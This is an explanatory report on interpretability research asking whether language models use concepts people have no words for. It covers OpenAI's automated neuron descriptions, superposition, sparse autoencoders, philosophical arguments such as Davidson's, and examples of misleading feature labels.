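# Do language models have concepts that people have no words for?

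## What Bills and colleagues suggested in 2023, and how they described neurons

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its predictions improve, and nobody specifies by hand how it should work. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside such networks. Much of this research involves matching parts of a network to concepts that people already have, such as legal clauses, French text or the refusal of a request. Researchers find no match for many parts, and one possible reason is that the model uses some concepts that people have no words for.

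Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI raised the possibility that language models have concepts people have no words for in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which reports an attempt to describe every neuron in one model automatically. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Most of the descriptions were poor. The meaning of a poor description depends on what a neuron is and on how the team measured how well the descriptions fit.

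### Tokens, activations and neurons

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens (whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.

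An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one position in the text. Researchers also use the word for a single number in that list.

A neuron is a single unit of the network, and the neurons discussed here are in the feed-forward part of each layer. Each one multiplies the incoming numbers by its own learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that brings most negative sums close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, set out the convention that a neuron has fired when its activation is positive. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons in each, or 307,200 altogether, and each neuron produces a hundred activations for a text of a hundred tokens.

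Neurons are a natural place to start because they are easy to locate and record. If a neuron fired only on the days of the week, "days of the week" would describe it completely. But few neurons are that specific. Many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated properties. The same neuron might fire on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says, "Most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions".

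### Features, and why neurons mix them

Since neurons often mix properties, researchers look for other units. A feature is a neuron, a direction or some other structure in the activations that is thought to track one property. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is also a list of numbers. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A single neuron is a direction with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

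There is good evidence that directions carry meaning. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, trace the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier systems learned for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". They also point to features with other shapes. For example, some models arrange the weekdays and the months around a circle, which they use in calendar arithmetic.

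The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and three features. Legal text pushes the neurons to (0.87, 0.5), DNA sequences push them to (−0.87, 0.5), and Hebrew script pushes them to (0, −1), so the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. A reading along the legal direction gives 1 when the text is legal and −0.5 when it is DNA or Hebrew, so a later layer that ignores negative values recovers "legal" without error. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because when legal text and DNA appear at once, the readings for both drop to 0.5. But the second neuron alone can't distinguish legal text from DNA, since its value is 0.5 for both. No short description of that neuron would be satisfactory, even though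 each of the three features is simple to describe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo this mixing by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Its first half assigns a strength to every feature, with most strengths set to zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training rewards sums close to the original activation and penalises using many features at once. In the constructed case, a successful SAE would learn the three directions and rewrite the activation (1.74, 1.0) as "legal text, strength 2".

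SAEs, which came into wide use on language models only after the work of Bills and colleagues, did not make every feature easy to describe. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, which applied SAEs to a far larger model, reports that many features were still hard to interpret and that many activated with no clear pattern. The SAE also lost information. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through it, performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

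All of this concerns when a feature is active. To find out what a feature does, researchers add it to a model's activations (steering) or remove it (ablation) and look at how the output changes. One example that Pierucci and colleagues collect is a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made a model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. Researchers only need to locate a direction to intervene on it, so they can do this with a feature that nobody has managed to describe.

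### How the team wrote and scored descriptions

A description here is a short natural-language statement of what a feature responds to or does. People used to write descriptions by hand after looking through texts on which a neuron was active, which was far too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills and colleagues used a language model to write the descriptions instead, and then used a language model again to check them.

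They first ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they drew examples from the 20 texts on which it was most active, because such examples led to better descriptions than random ones did (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). They then gave GPT-4 these examples, with each token paired with the neuron's activation on it, and asked it to state briefly what the neuron fires on.

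The team then checked the description by giving it to a language model, called the simulator, along with a text but not the neuron's true activations. The simulator had to predict the activation on each token. To make this possible, the team rescaled activations to run from 0 to 10, which lost some precision. They then compared the predicted values with the true ones, usually using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. The result is a description score, which measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active.

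A small made-up example shows what kind of explanation scores well. The sentence "Rain fell on Monday, so the match was off" has ten tokens, and the second column gives a neuron's true activation on each. GPT-4 might first propose the explanation "words about rain" and, after a revision, "rain, and plans called off". The last two columns give the activations a simulator might predict from each explanation.

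| Token | True activation | Predicted from "words about rain" | Predicted from "rain, and plans called off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| fell | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| so | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| off | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is based on how far each value is from the average of its column, which is 2 for the true activations and 1 for the first set of predictions. Multiplying the two differences for each token and adding the products gives 48. Squaring the differences and adding them within each column gives 72 for the true values and 58 for the predictions. The correlation is 48 divided by the square root of 72 × 58, or about 0.74. For the revised description, the same steps give 88 divided by the square root of 72 × 128, or about 0.92.

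The revised description scores higher even though it predicts 10 for "off" where the true value is 6, because correlation depends mostly on the pattern of highs and lows and much less on their exact size. Neither description accounts for the weak activity on "so" and "was", but this lowers their scores only slightly. The choice of text affects the score more. If the sample had stopped after "Rain fell on Monday", the first description would have scored a perfect 1, and nothing in the result would have suggested that the neuron also responds to a cancelled match.

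Most neurons are silent on most tokens, so a handful of random texts may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which combines texts that activate the neuron strongly with texts drawn at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that this score used five texts of each kind per neuron. Their own tests later found high error rates even among the best-scoring descriptions.

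The team's second measure used ablation in a broad sense, and Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard. The researchers overwrite the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. They then do the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first shift to the second, so it equals 1 if the simulated values leave the model's output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This comes closer than correlation to measuring whether the description captures what affects the model's output. But it takes more compute, and since correlation seemed to follow it reasonably well, correlation became the standard.

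One of the team's checks bears directly on concepts without words. Language models both wrote and judged the descriptions, so a description could in principle help the simulator through some association that means nothing to a human reader. To test for this, the researchers asked people to compare descriptions, and people tended to prefer those with higher scores. A different weakness, which Feldhus and Kopf stress, is that the score also depends on the simulator's skill, so an accurate description gets a low score if the simulator cannot apply it.

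### What they found

The results belong to 2023 and to models that are now old. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number in the released data at about 1,700. On either count it is well under one percent of the neurons. A score of 0.8 meant that, by GPT-4's reckoning, the description accounted for most of the behavior of the neuron where it was most active, and OpenAI added that most of these well-described neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. (OpenAI later disclosed a bug in how it had computed activations. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, puts the typical error for the small version of GPT-2 at about 0.009, too little to change the picture.)

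Descriptions of neurons in later layers also scored lower than those of neurons in earlier ones, and scores fell steeply in larger models. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that later layers are harder to describe.

The low scores were partly due to GPT-4's limits. Its descriptions were worse than people's, and more capable models wrote better descriptions than less capable ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 listed possible counterexamples and then revised its description using the neuron's activations on them, as in the constructed example above. The team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not describe well. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later reported that language models wrote descriptions similar to people's, at a small fraction of the earlier cost. However, its test used SAE features, which are meant to be easier to describe than neurons, so it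 does not show that language models can now describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL well.

Another experiment suggests that the neurons themselves were a large part of the difficulty. In the layer the team chose for comparison, single neurons had an average top-and-random score of 0.147. The researchers then searched the same layer for directions that could be described well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations came closer to the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, which Atkinson and Feucht place above roughly 98.5 percent of the original neurons. Only the choice of unit had changed, since the model, layer and describing method were the same.

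That gap is hard to explain by GPT-4's limited vocabulary or skill alone. It fits well with polysemantic neurons that mix several describable properties. But the search selected for directions that were easy to describe, so it was bound to favor familiar concepts. The result doesn't show how much of the layer's activity such directions cover, or whether the model uses them.

### The suggestion

Bills and colleagues suggested that neurons might represent unnamed concepts when they listed the limitations of their method. They had asked for short descriptions, but a neuron's behavior might be too complex to describe briefly. According to OpenAI's summary, a neuron could be highly polysemantic, meaning that it represents many distinct concepts, or it "could represent single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for".

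In the paper, Bills and colleagues go further than the summary and suggest two origins for such a concept. The first is the training task. A model that learns to predict the next token may come to track statistical constructs that are useful for little else. An imagined example is a running total of forty weak cues, from sentence length to the spelling of the previous word, that together shift the odds of a comma. People have no word for such a total because they have never needed one.

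The second possible origin is that the model has found a natural abstraction before people have. A natural abstraction is a category that the structure of the world makes useful to many different learners. "Isotope" was an example in 1900, when atoms of the same element already came in different weights but chemists had not yet drawn the distinction or named it. If a neuron tracked a category like that, a full explanation of the neuron would teach us something new about the world as well as about the model.

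It matters which of the two is right because people could presumably learn a concept of the second kind and use it, while one of the first kind might never be worth the effort. The paper made the suggestion as a caveat about what the method might miss. It did not try to decide between the two, and evidence that bears on the choice came only later. It also did not present a particular neuron as an example and rule out the alternatives for it.

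Polysemanticity is the simpler of OpenAI's two explanations because it requires only that familiar concepts share a neuron. The search for better directions gives it some support, but it cannot be assumed for any given neuron. A neuron that fires on contract law, chess endings and apologies looks like a mixture of three concepts, but it would look the same if the three had something in common that no reader had noticed.

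OpenAI also acknowledged that the method describes a neuron only by the text it responds to, and leaves out its effect on the text the model produces. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on periods might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and "fires on periods" would score well either way. Conversely, a neuron with a simple effect on the output may respond to such varied inputs that every description of them scores badly.

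A neuron's best description might score only 0.1 for several reasons. GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a person would spot, or the simulator may have misapplied a good description. The ten texts may have been a poor sample. The neuron may mix several ordinary concepts, or its role may lie in its effect on the output. It may also track a single concept that nobody has a word for. A researcher can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations is right.

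## What would count as a concept with no human counterpart

This report sorts concepts that people have no word for into three grades. An unnamed concept is one that a phrase conveys perfectly well. An undescribed concept is one that nobody has managed to describe briefly, but that people could learn from examples. An alien concept is one that no person could ever grasp. Discussions of language models often fail to separate these grades, although evidence that a model has unnamed concepts is far from enough to show that it has alien ones. The terms are the report's own, since the literature has no agreed names for the three cases.

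### Unnamed, undescribed and alien concepts

An unnamed concept has no single word, but a short phrase can convey it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives as one example the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, roughly a sense of warmth and coziness in company. English has no word for it, but that phrase conveys most of its meaning.

Their other example, the Korean *jeong*, is harder to classify. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Kim (2023) explains it as a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim adds that really understanding it would require knowing a good deal about Korean culture. This explanation conveys part of the concept, so there is no sharp boundary between concepts that lack a name and concepts that lack a description.

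A concept is undescribed if people could learn it but no known short description conveys it. The best examples come from chess. AlphaZero, a system that learned the game only by playing against itself, makes moves that experts find hard to explain. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for the concepts behind such moves. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four leading grandmasters, along with AlphaZero's moves but no verbal explanation. Afterwards, the grandmasters were better at finding similar moves in new positions.

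In the strict sense, an alien concept is one that a model uses but that people could not grasp through any description or teaching. Nobody has a confirmed example, but a hypothetical one can illustrate the idea. Suppose a feature adds up ten thousand weak cues in a text, weighting each according to which others are present. A person could apply this rule with a computer, but might never learn to sort new texts by it unaided or see why those texts belonged together.

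A failed attempt to teach people a concept does not show that the concept has no human counterpart. Kim mentions that there were some AlphaZero concepts that none of the grandmasters learned, but also that coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new idea. The grandmasters in the experiment got far less help than that.

Differences between human languages show that people can lack a word without lacking the concept. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, had Russian and English speakers sort 20 shades of blue, numbered from lightest to darkest. On average, the Russian speakers put the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy* at 8.7, and the English speakers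 put the boundary between "light blue" and "dark blue" at 8.6. The boundaries may be so close partly because both groups were dividing the same range in two, but the English speakers had no trouble making the distinction. They were also about as accurate as the Russian speakers at picking out identical shades (96.5 percent against 95.7 percent).

Russian speakers were, however, 124 milliseconds faster at telling very similar shades apart when the shades fell on opposite sides of the boundary. English speakers showed no such advantage. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse digits silently, which suggests that the words themselves were helping. Even this effect is in doubt, because later experiments with the same tasks did not find it at this boundary. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, also found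 that early brain responses once taken as signs of color categories follow hue, saturation and luminance contrast instead. At most, then, having a word made a distinction quicker to use. The lack of a single word for a feature in a language model is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of anything unusual.

### What the existing definitions cover

Much of the discussion goes back to a diagram that Kim introduced in 2022, with two overlapping circles, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. The overlap, M ∩ H, is the knowledge they share, and M − H is the knowledge found only in the machine. Kim's standard example of something in M − H is move 37, which the Go-playing system AlphaGo made in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Kim says that players might be able to explain that one move afterward in pages of detail, but that they do not know how to generalize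 it to other positions.

In this diagram, H is what people know now, so people may still be able to learn a concept in M − H. Schut and colleagues set out to move such concepts into H by teaching them. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and machines appear to share, such as positive and negative sentiment, would turn out to differ on close inspection. But if every small difference counts, almost every feature in a model is a concept that people lack, and the claim that models have such concepts becomes much less interesting.

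Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the same two sets, which they call C_M and C_H, but define a narrower category. They accept that people could come to understand many of the machine's concepts with effort, translation or a good explanation. They reserve the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that matter to the model's computation and are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms.

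Pierucci and colleagues define "xeno-representations" relative to one model. M is the set of distinctions that the model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, and the xeno-representations are the rest, X = M \ H. The word "available" leaves open whether X contains concepts that people lack today or concepts that they could never have. One of their hypothetical examples, the "echoid", makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They grant that people could describe it completely, so by their own definition it should not be in X.

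| | In Kim's M − H? | Alien for Ayonrinde and Jaburi? | In X for Pierucci and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed concept | No, if people already have the concept | No | No by the definition, but the echoid is an exception |
| Undescribed concept | Yes, until people learn it | No | Yes, while people have no adequate concept for it |
| Alien concept | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The counting argument

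Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the descriptions people could write. A model's state at a given point in its computation is a list of activations z = (z₁, …, zₘ). They treat any set of such states as a property, such as the set of all states whose activation along the refusal direction exceeds some threshold. A description is a finite string of symbols.

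Every description is a finite string, and finite strings can go in a single numbered list, with the shortest first. If activations can take any real value, there are infinitely many states, and a theorem of Georg Cantor implies that the properties of those states cannot fit in any numbered list. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the properties that the descriptions pick out, and choose an endless sequence of different states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Define a property Q that, for every n, contains sₙ exactly when Pₙ does not. Q differs from every Pₙ, so no description picks it out.

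Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. Any property can be described by a string of N binary digits, one for each state, but nearly all properties have no description much shorter than that. For example, a tiny network with three units that can each take four values has 64 states and 2^64 properties. There are fewer than 2^45 strings of 44 or fewer binary digits, so at most one property in about 524,000 could have a description that short.

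The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show which properties a trained model uses. Q was constructed only to differ from the entries on a list, and there is no reason to think that any network computes it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They say that most properties are arbitrary divisions of the space of states, and that only evidence from trained models can show whether any of their representations are beyond human description. An idealized thermometer would also pass the counting test, though nobody concludes that thermometers have concepts beyond human understanding. It passes because its possible readings form an infinite set, which has more properties than there are descriptions.

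Another problem with the infinite version of the counting argument is that nobody could ever pick out and study the properties it shows to be indescribable. Any feature that a researcher finds already has a finite description of a kind, such as "the states in which this direction exceeds this threshold". The feature's meaning may still be hard to put into words, but the counting argument does not bear on that.

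Pierucci and colleagues make two related points that also concern what is possible and do not establish what a model uses. The first is that theorems show networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and the conditions of those theorems do not require that people understand the result. The second is that there is a midpoint between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and people have no concept for it. They add that the midpoint matters only if the model does something with it.

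Training may even select against most of the properties counted in the argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that a model can handle new inputs only by exploiting regularities, which are patterns that allow a shorter description. A property that is just an arbitrary list of states would be of little use on text the model has never seen. But a distinction that a network can represent compactly may still take many words to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

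### The argument from biased search

Networks might be able to organize information in many ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts they already had. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. They argue that researchers have mostly looked for what they could already name. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, needs examples that people have labeled for that property. Network Dissection, a method for image models, compares each unit with a fixed vocabulary of concepts such as objects, textures and colors. Methods like these cannot find a concept that is missing from the researcher's list.

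Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that they still depend on human theory. Anyone who trains one assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. If a concept did not fit those assumptions, the SAE might miss it or split it into pieces. Researchers also tend to judge SAEs by whether people can label the features, which again favors familiar concepts.

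Kim gives an example of how badly assuming that machines share human concepts can mislead people. Some methods explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless. The highlighted images looked almost the same as before. An explanation that looks sensible to people can therefore have little to do with what the network learned.

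These are good reasons not to treat a model's known features as a fair sample of all its features. They are not evidence that the rest include alien concepts, because the unexamined features may contain nothing of interest. Researchers also find more than familiar concepts. When Bills and colleagues examined neurons without starting from a list of concepts, most of the neurons were hard to describe.

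Even a search for unfamiliar concepts can favor the more accessible ones. Schut and colleagues kept only the chess concepts they could teach to another AI system. That made sense for an experiment on teaching, but it probably removed the concepts people would have found hardest to learn.

### The argument from human text, and whether scale changes it

The most obvious reason to doubt that language models have alien concepts is that they learn from text that people wrote. That text is full of human categories, and a model has to track many of them to predict it well. Companies then train models further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should make a model's concepts overlap heavily with human ones. Training on human data also weakens the comparison with chess, because AlphaZero learned without seeing any human games.

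But text also carries patterns that its writers could not describe. English speakers write "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", although few of them could state the rule. A model can learn such a pattern whether or not anyone has a concept for it. Because models learn from human text, their concepts probably overlap heavily with human ones, which makes any given feature less likely to lack a human counterpart, but the overlap may not be complete.

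Later training can also pull a model away from human usage. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela on agents that first learned to communicate in human language. When further training rewarded only success at a task, the agents' messages drifted from ordinary language but remained useful to them. The work studied messages between agents, not features inside one model, so it is only indirect evidence about concepts.

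Hewitt and colleagues expect any remaining gap to widen as models improve, rather than close by itself, since future systems will do things that people do not yet know how to do. But superhuman performance does not require new concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources for it: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. A system that relied on computing power alone could beat every human expert using only familiar concepts.

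### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a general principle that would imply that alien concepts are rare or nonexistent. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behavior. It applies to intelligences that have "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", a qualification meant to limit it to minds of a comparable kind. The weak form claims only that people can understand "most important behavior". Both forms assume that people have enough time and can use good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

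They offer this as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for its truth. They do argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak form, because researchers could not get far if they couldn't understand most of what mattered in a model. That is a reason to want the principle to be true and to find out whether it is, but not a reason to believe it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare the principle with the physicist David Deutsch's idea that explanation may be universal in the way that computation is. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind that can explain things can understand any other such mind. The comparison is suggestive, but simulating something is not the same as understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could do all the arithmetic in a language model by hand and reproduce its output exactly,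 without understanding the model any better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also have not yet defined an explanatory complexity class. Until someone does, it is hard to say what would refute the principle, because one could always place a puzzling model in a different class.

If true, the strong form rules out any alien concept that is important to a model's behavior, while the weak form allows some. How much these matter depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained as a possible measure, but a feature that is active once in a million tokens would explain almost none of the variance and could still control whether the model follows a dangerous instruction. Neither form counts against unnamed or undescribed concepts. The strong form even predicts that people could come to understand any undescribed concept that matters to a model's behavior.

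### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson objected to the idea that someone could have concepts radically different from ours. He was writing about people and cultures, and he treated a conceptual scheme as something that comes with a language. On this view, two groups have different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language, so he asked what could count as evidence of an untranslatable language.

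Davidson's answer depends on how people interpret each other. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The companion may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or may use the word "yawl" differently. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, a difference in usage is more likely. Interpreters have to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time, because the sentences that the speaker accepts as true depend on both. With a completely unknown language, they can only begin by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, which Davidson calls charity. Interpreters who succeed therefore always find that they share many beliefs with the speakers, and if they fail, they have little reason to think that the speakers have a language at all.

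Davidson argues that we don't understand truth well enough apart from translation to make sense of an alien scheme that is "largely true but not translatable". To say when a sentence in another language is true, we have to give its truth conditions in a sentence of our own. He also imagines that people can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people cannot translate Plutonian directly. To know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian, we would have to rely on our own translation of what they said about it. The same difficulty would arise if one AI model's output described a feature in another model as standing for something people cannot grasp.

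Davidson's argument is strongest against a total failure of translation, but language models are not such a case. They answer questions in English, and researchers have matched many of their features to familiar concepts. Davidson allows that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, and that people can make sense of such a gap when most of the language can be translated. His argument therefore does not rule out concepts that people have not named or described. But he also claims that partial failures give no firm basis for talk of different conceptual schemes, because nothing forces us to treat a disagreement as a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes his conclusion, offering counterexamples and arguing that the step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" rests on an equivocation.

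Davidson's interpreter also has much less evidence than an interpretability researcher does. The interpreter's basic evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true. A researcher can record every activation in a model, and can use steering or ablation to show, without translating a feature, that it affects the model's output. But this does not fully answer Davidson's challenge. If nobody can say what a feature is about, it is unclear why anyone should call it a concept and not just a mechanism that affects the output.

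### Designation before interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues respond to this kind of difficulty by separating designation from interpretation. Designating a feature means picking it out by its location, its coordinates or a repeatable procedure for finding it, while interpreting it means explaining what distinction it represents in terms people understand. They compare this to research on sperm whales, in which researchers can describe the rhythm and tempo of the whales' calls in detail, although much of what the calls communicate is still unknown.

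The distinction matters because researchers cannot directly apply the usual tests for representation unless they can say what property they are testing for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from Jacqueline Harding, say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, removing that information makes the model worse at its task, and inserting it into the activations for an input that lacks the property makes the model more likely to treat the input as having it.

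Pierucci and colleagues use a looser definition. They count a structure as a representation if it systematically tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and plays a reproducible part in the computation. Researchers can look for evidence of both before they know what the regularity is, and the paper sketches experiments for doing so. A feature that meets both conditions is worth studying further, and researchers can reasonably suspect that it tracks something coherent. But people may still have a concept for it, since, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, a feature can have a clear causal role and later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

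Showing that a concept is alien would be much harder than showing that it is undescribed. A feature can provisionally be called "undescribed" if it passes these tests, every attempt to describe it has failed, and there is some sign that people could learn the concept. One good description would then show that it was merely unnamed. But no number of failed descriptions could show that all future ones will fail too. There is no general mathematical way around this, because no computer program can find the shortest description of every possible pattern. Even a proof that a concept's shortest description was very long would not show that the concept was alien, because people learn many things they could never fully describe, such as faces and the sound of a friend's voice.

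## Descriptions that look right and are wrong

People might never notice that a feature with no human counterpart is hard to describe. When researchers ask a language model to describe a feature, it almost always produces a description, usually in the closest ordinary words. If the feature's strongest examples fit those words, a person who checks them will probably accept the description, and nobody will look further. This would be an interpretability illusion, which is a description or test result that seems to explain a feature but doesn't.

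Researchers have found many wrong descriptions. But in most of the cases they have traced to a cause, the description was of something simpler than it suggested, such as a string of letters.

### How the nearest word hides a mismatch

Suppose a feature fires on 200 tokens in a corpus of ten million. A language model writes a description of the feature from the 20 tokens on which it is most active, each shown in context. Nineteen of them come from apologies, so the model writes the label "apologies". A person reading the same 20 examples would probably choose the same label and dismiss the twentieth, a newspaper correction, as noise.

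The label is much less accurate on the other 180 tokens. Of the 200 tokens on which the feature fires, only 60 (30 percent) belong to apologies. The other 140 include more newspaper corrections, contract clauses that cancel earlier clauses, and knitting instructions for unpicking a row. The feature also misses most apologies. The corpus contains 5,000 tokens that belong to them, and the feature fires on only 1.2 percent of those.

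The label is both too narrow and too broad, and a top-and-random test would probably reveal neither error. The texts that activate the feature strongly come from the part of the range where the label works. If the test's five random texts have 64 tokens each, the expected number of tokens from apologies is only 0.16 out of 320, so most samples would contain no apology on which the feature fails to activate.

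The feature in this example may track taking back something already said or done, which a phrase can convey but no single word quite covers. It may also mix several familiar concepts, or track something that no short phrase conveys. The label "apologies" hides all three possibilities. Natural language autoencoders turn a whole activation into a passage of text, but these longer descriptions can also contain false details.

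### Patterns in the strongest examples

A feature's strongest examples often share a pattern even when the feature has no single meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model. BERT can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most.

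On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song meant. On Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most opened with dates, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. On online novels, the sentences that activated it most described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, the team took the top sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions and mixed them with 29 sets of random sentences. Two annotators judged each set of ten without knowing which kind it was. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern among the top ten examples is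 weak evidence that a model uses a direction for anything.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie farthest along any direction are often near each other and share a topic. Each dataset also fills its own region of the space, so the topic changes from one dataset to another. The annotators contributed too, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

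A random direction could easily make someone suspect a concept that people lack, just as neuron 221 might if they saw its patterns of song meanings, dates and pockets together. Some of BERT's directions did keep a stable meaning. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose, in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, but far less than the 23 to 30 percent that showed a steady trend within a single dataset. The study covered whole sentences in BERT's last layer, so its exact rates may not carry over to features that fire on single tokens.

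### Confident labels for the wrong thing

A high description score does not rule out errors like these. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions Bills and colleagues had scored at 0.8 or higher. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired on it. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

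On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the text that made them fire matched those descriptions. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing, so very weak activations may account for some of the errors. Within this group, descriptions with higher scores were no more accurate, but the scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, so a trend would be hard to detect.

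Vague wording also made many descriptions hard to refute. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in the original data contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues point out that "related food items" could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. A generous reader can count almost any loosely related example as fitting such a description.

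SAE features get misleading labels too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Another language model had labeled the features. One labeled "references to coffee" actually fired on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". The feature also influenced whether the model wrote that token. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but when the researchers suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead.

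Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labeled as being about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another feature, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. A feature whose label mentions climate change fired on more than 96 percent of tokens.

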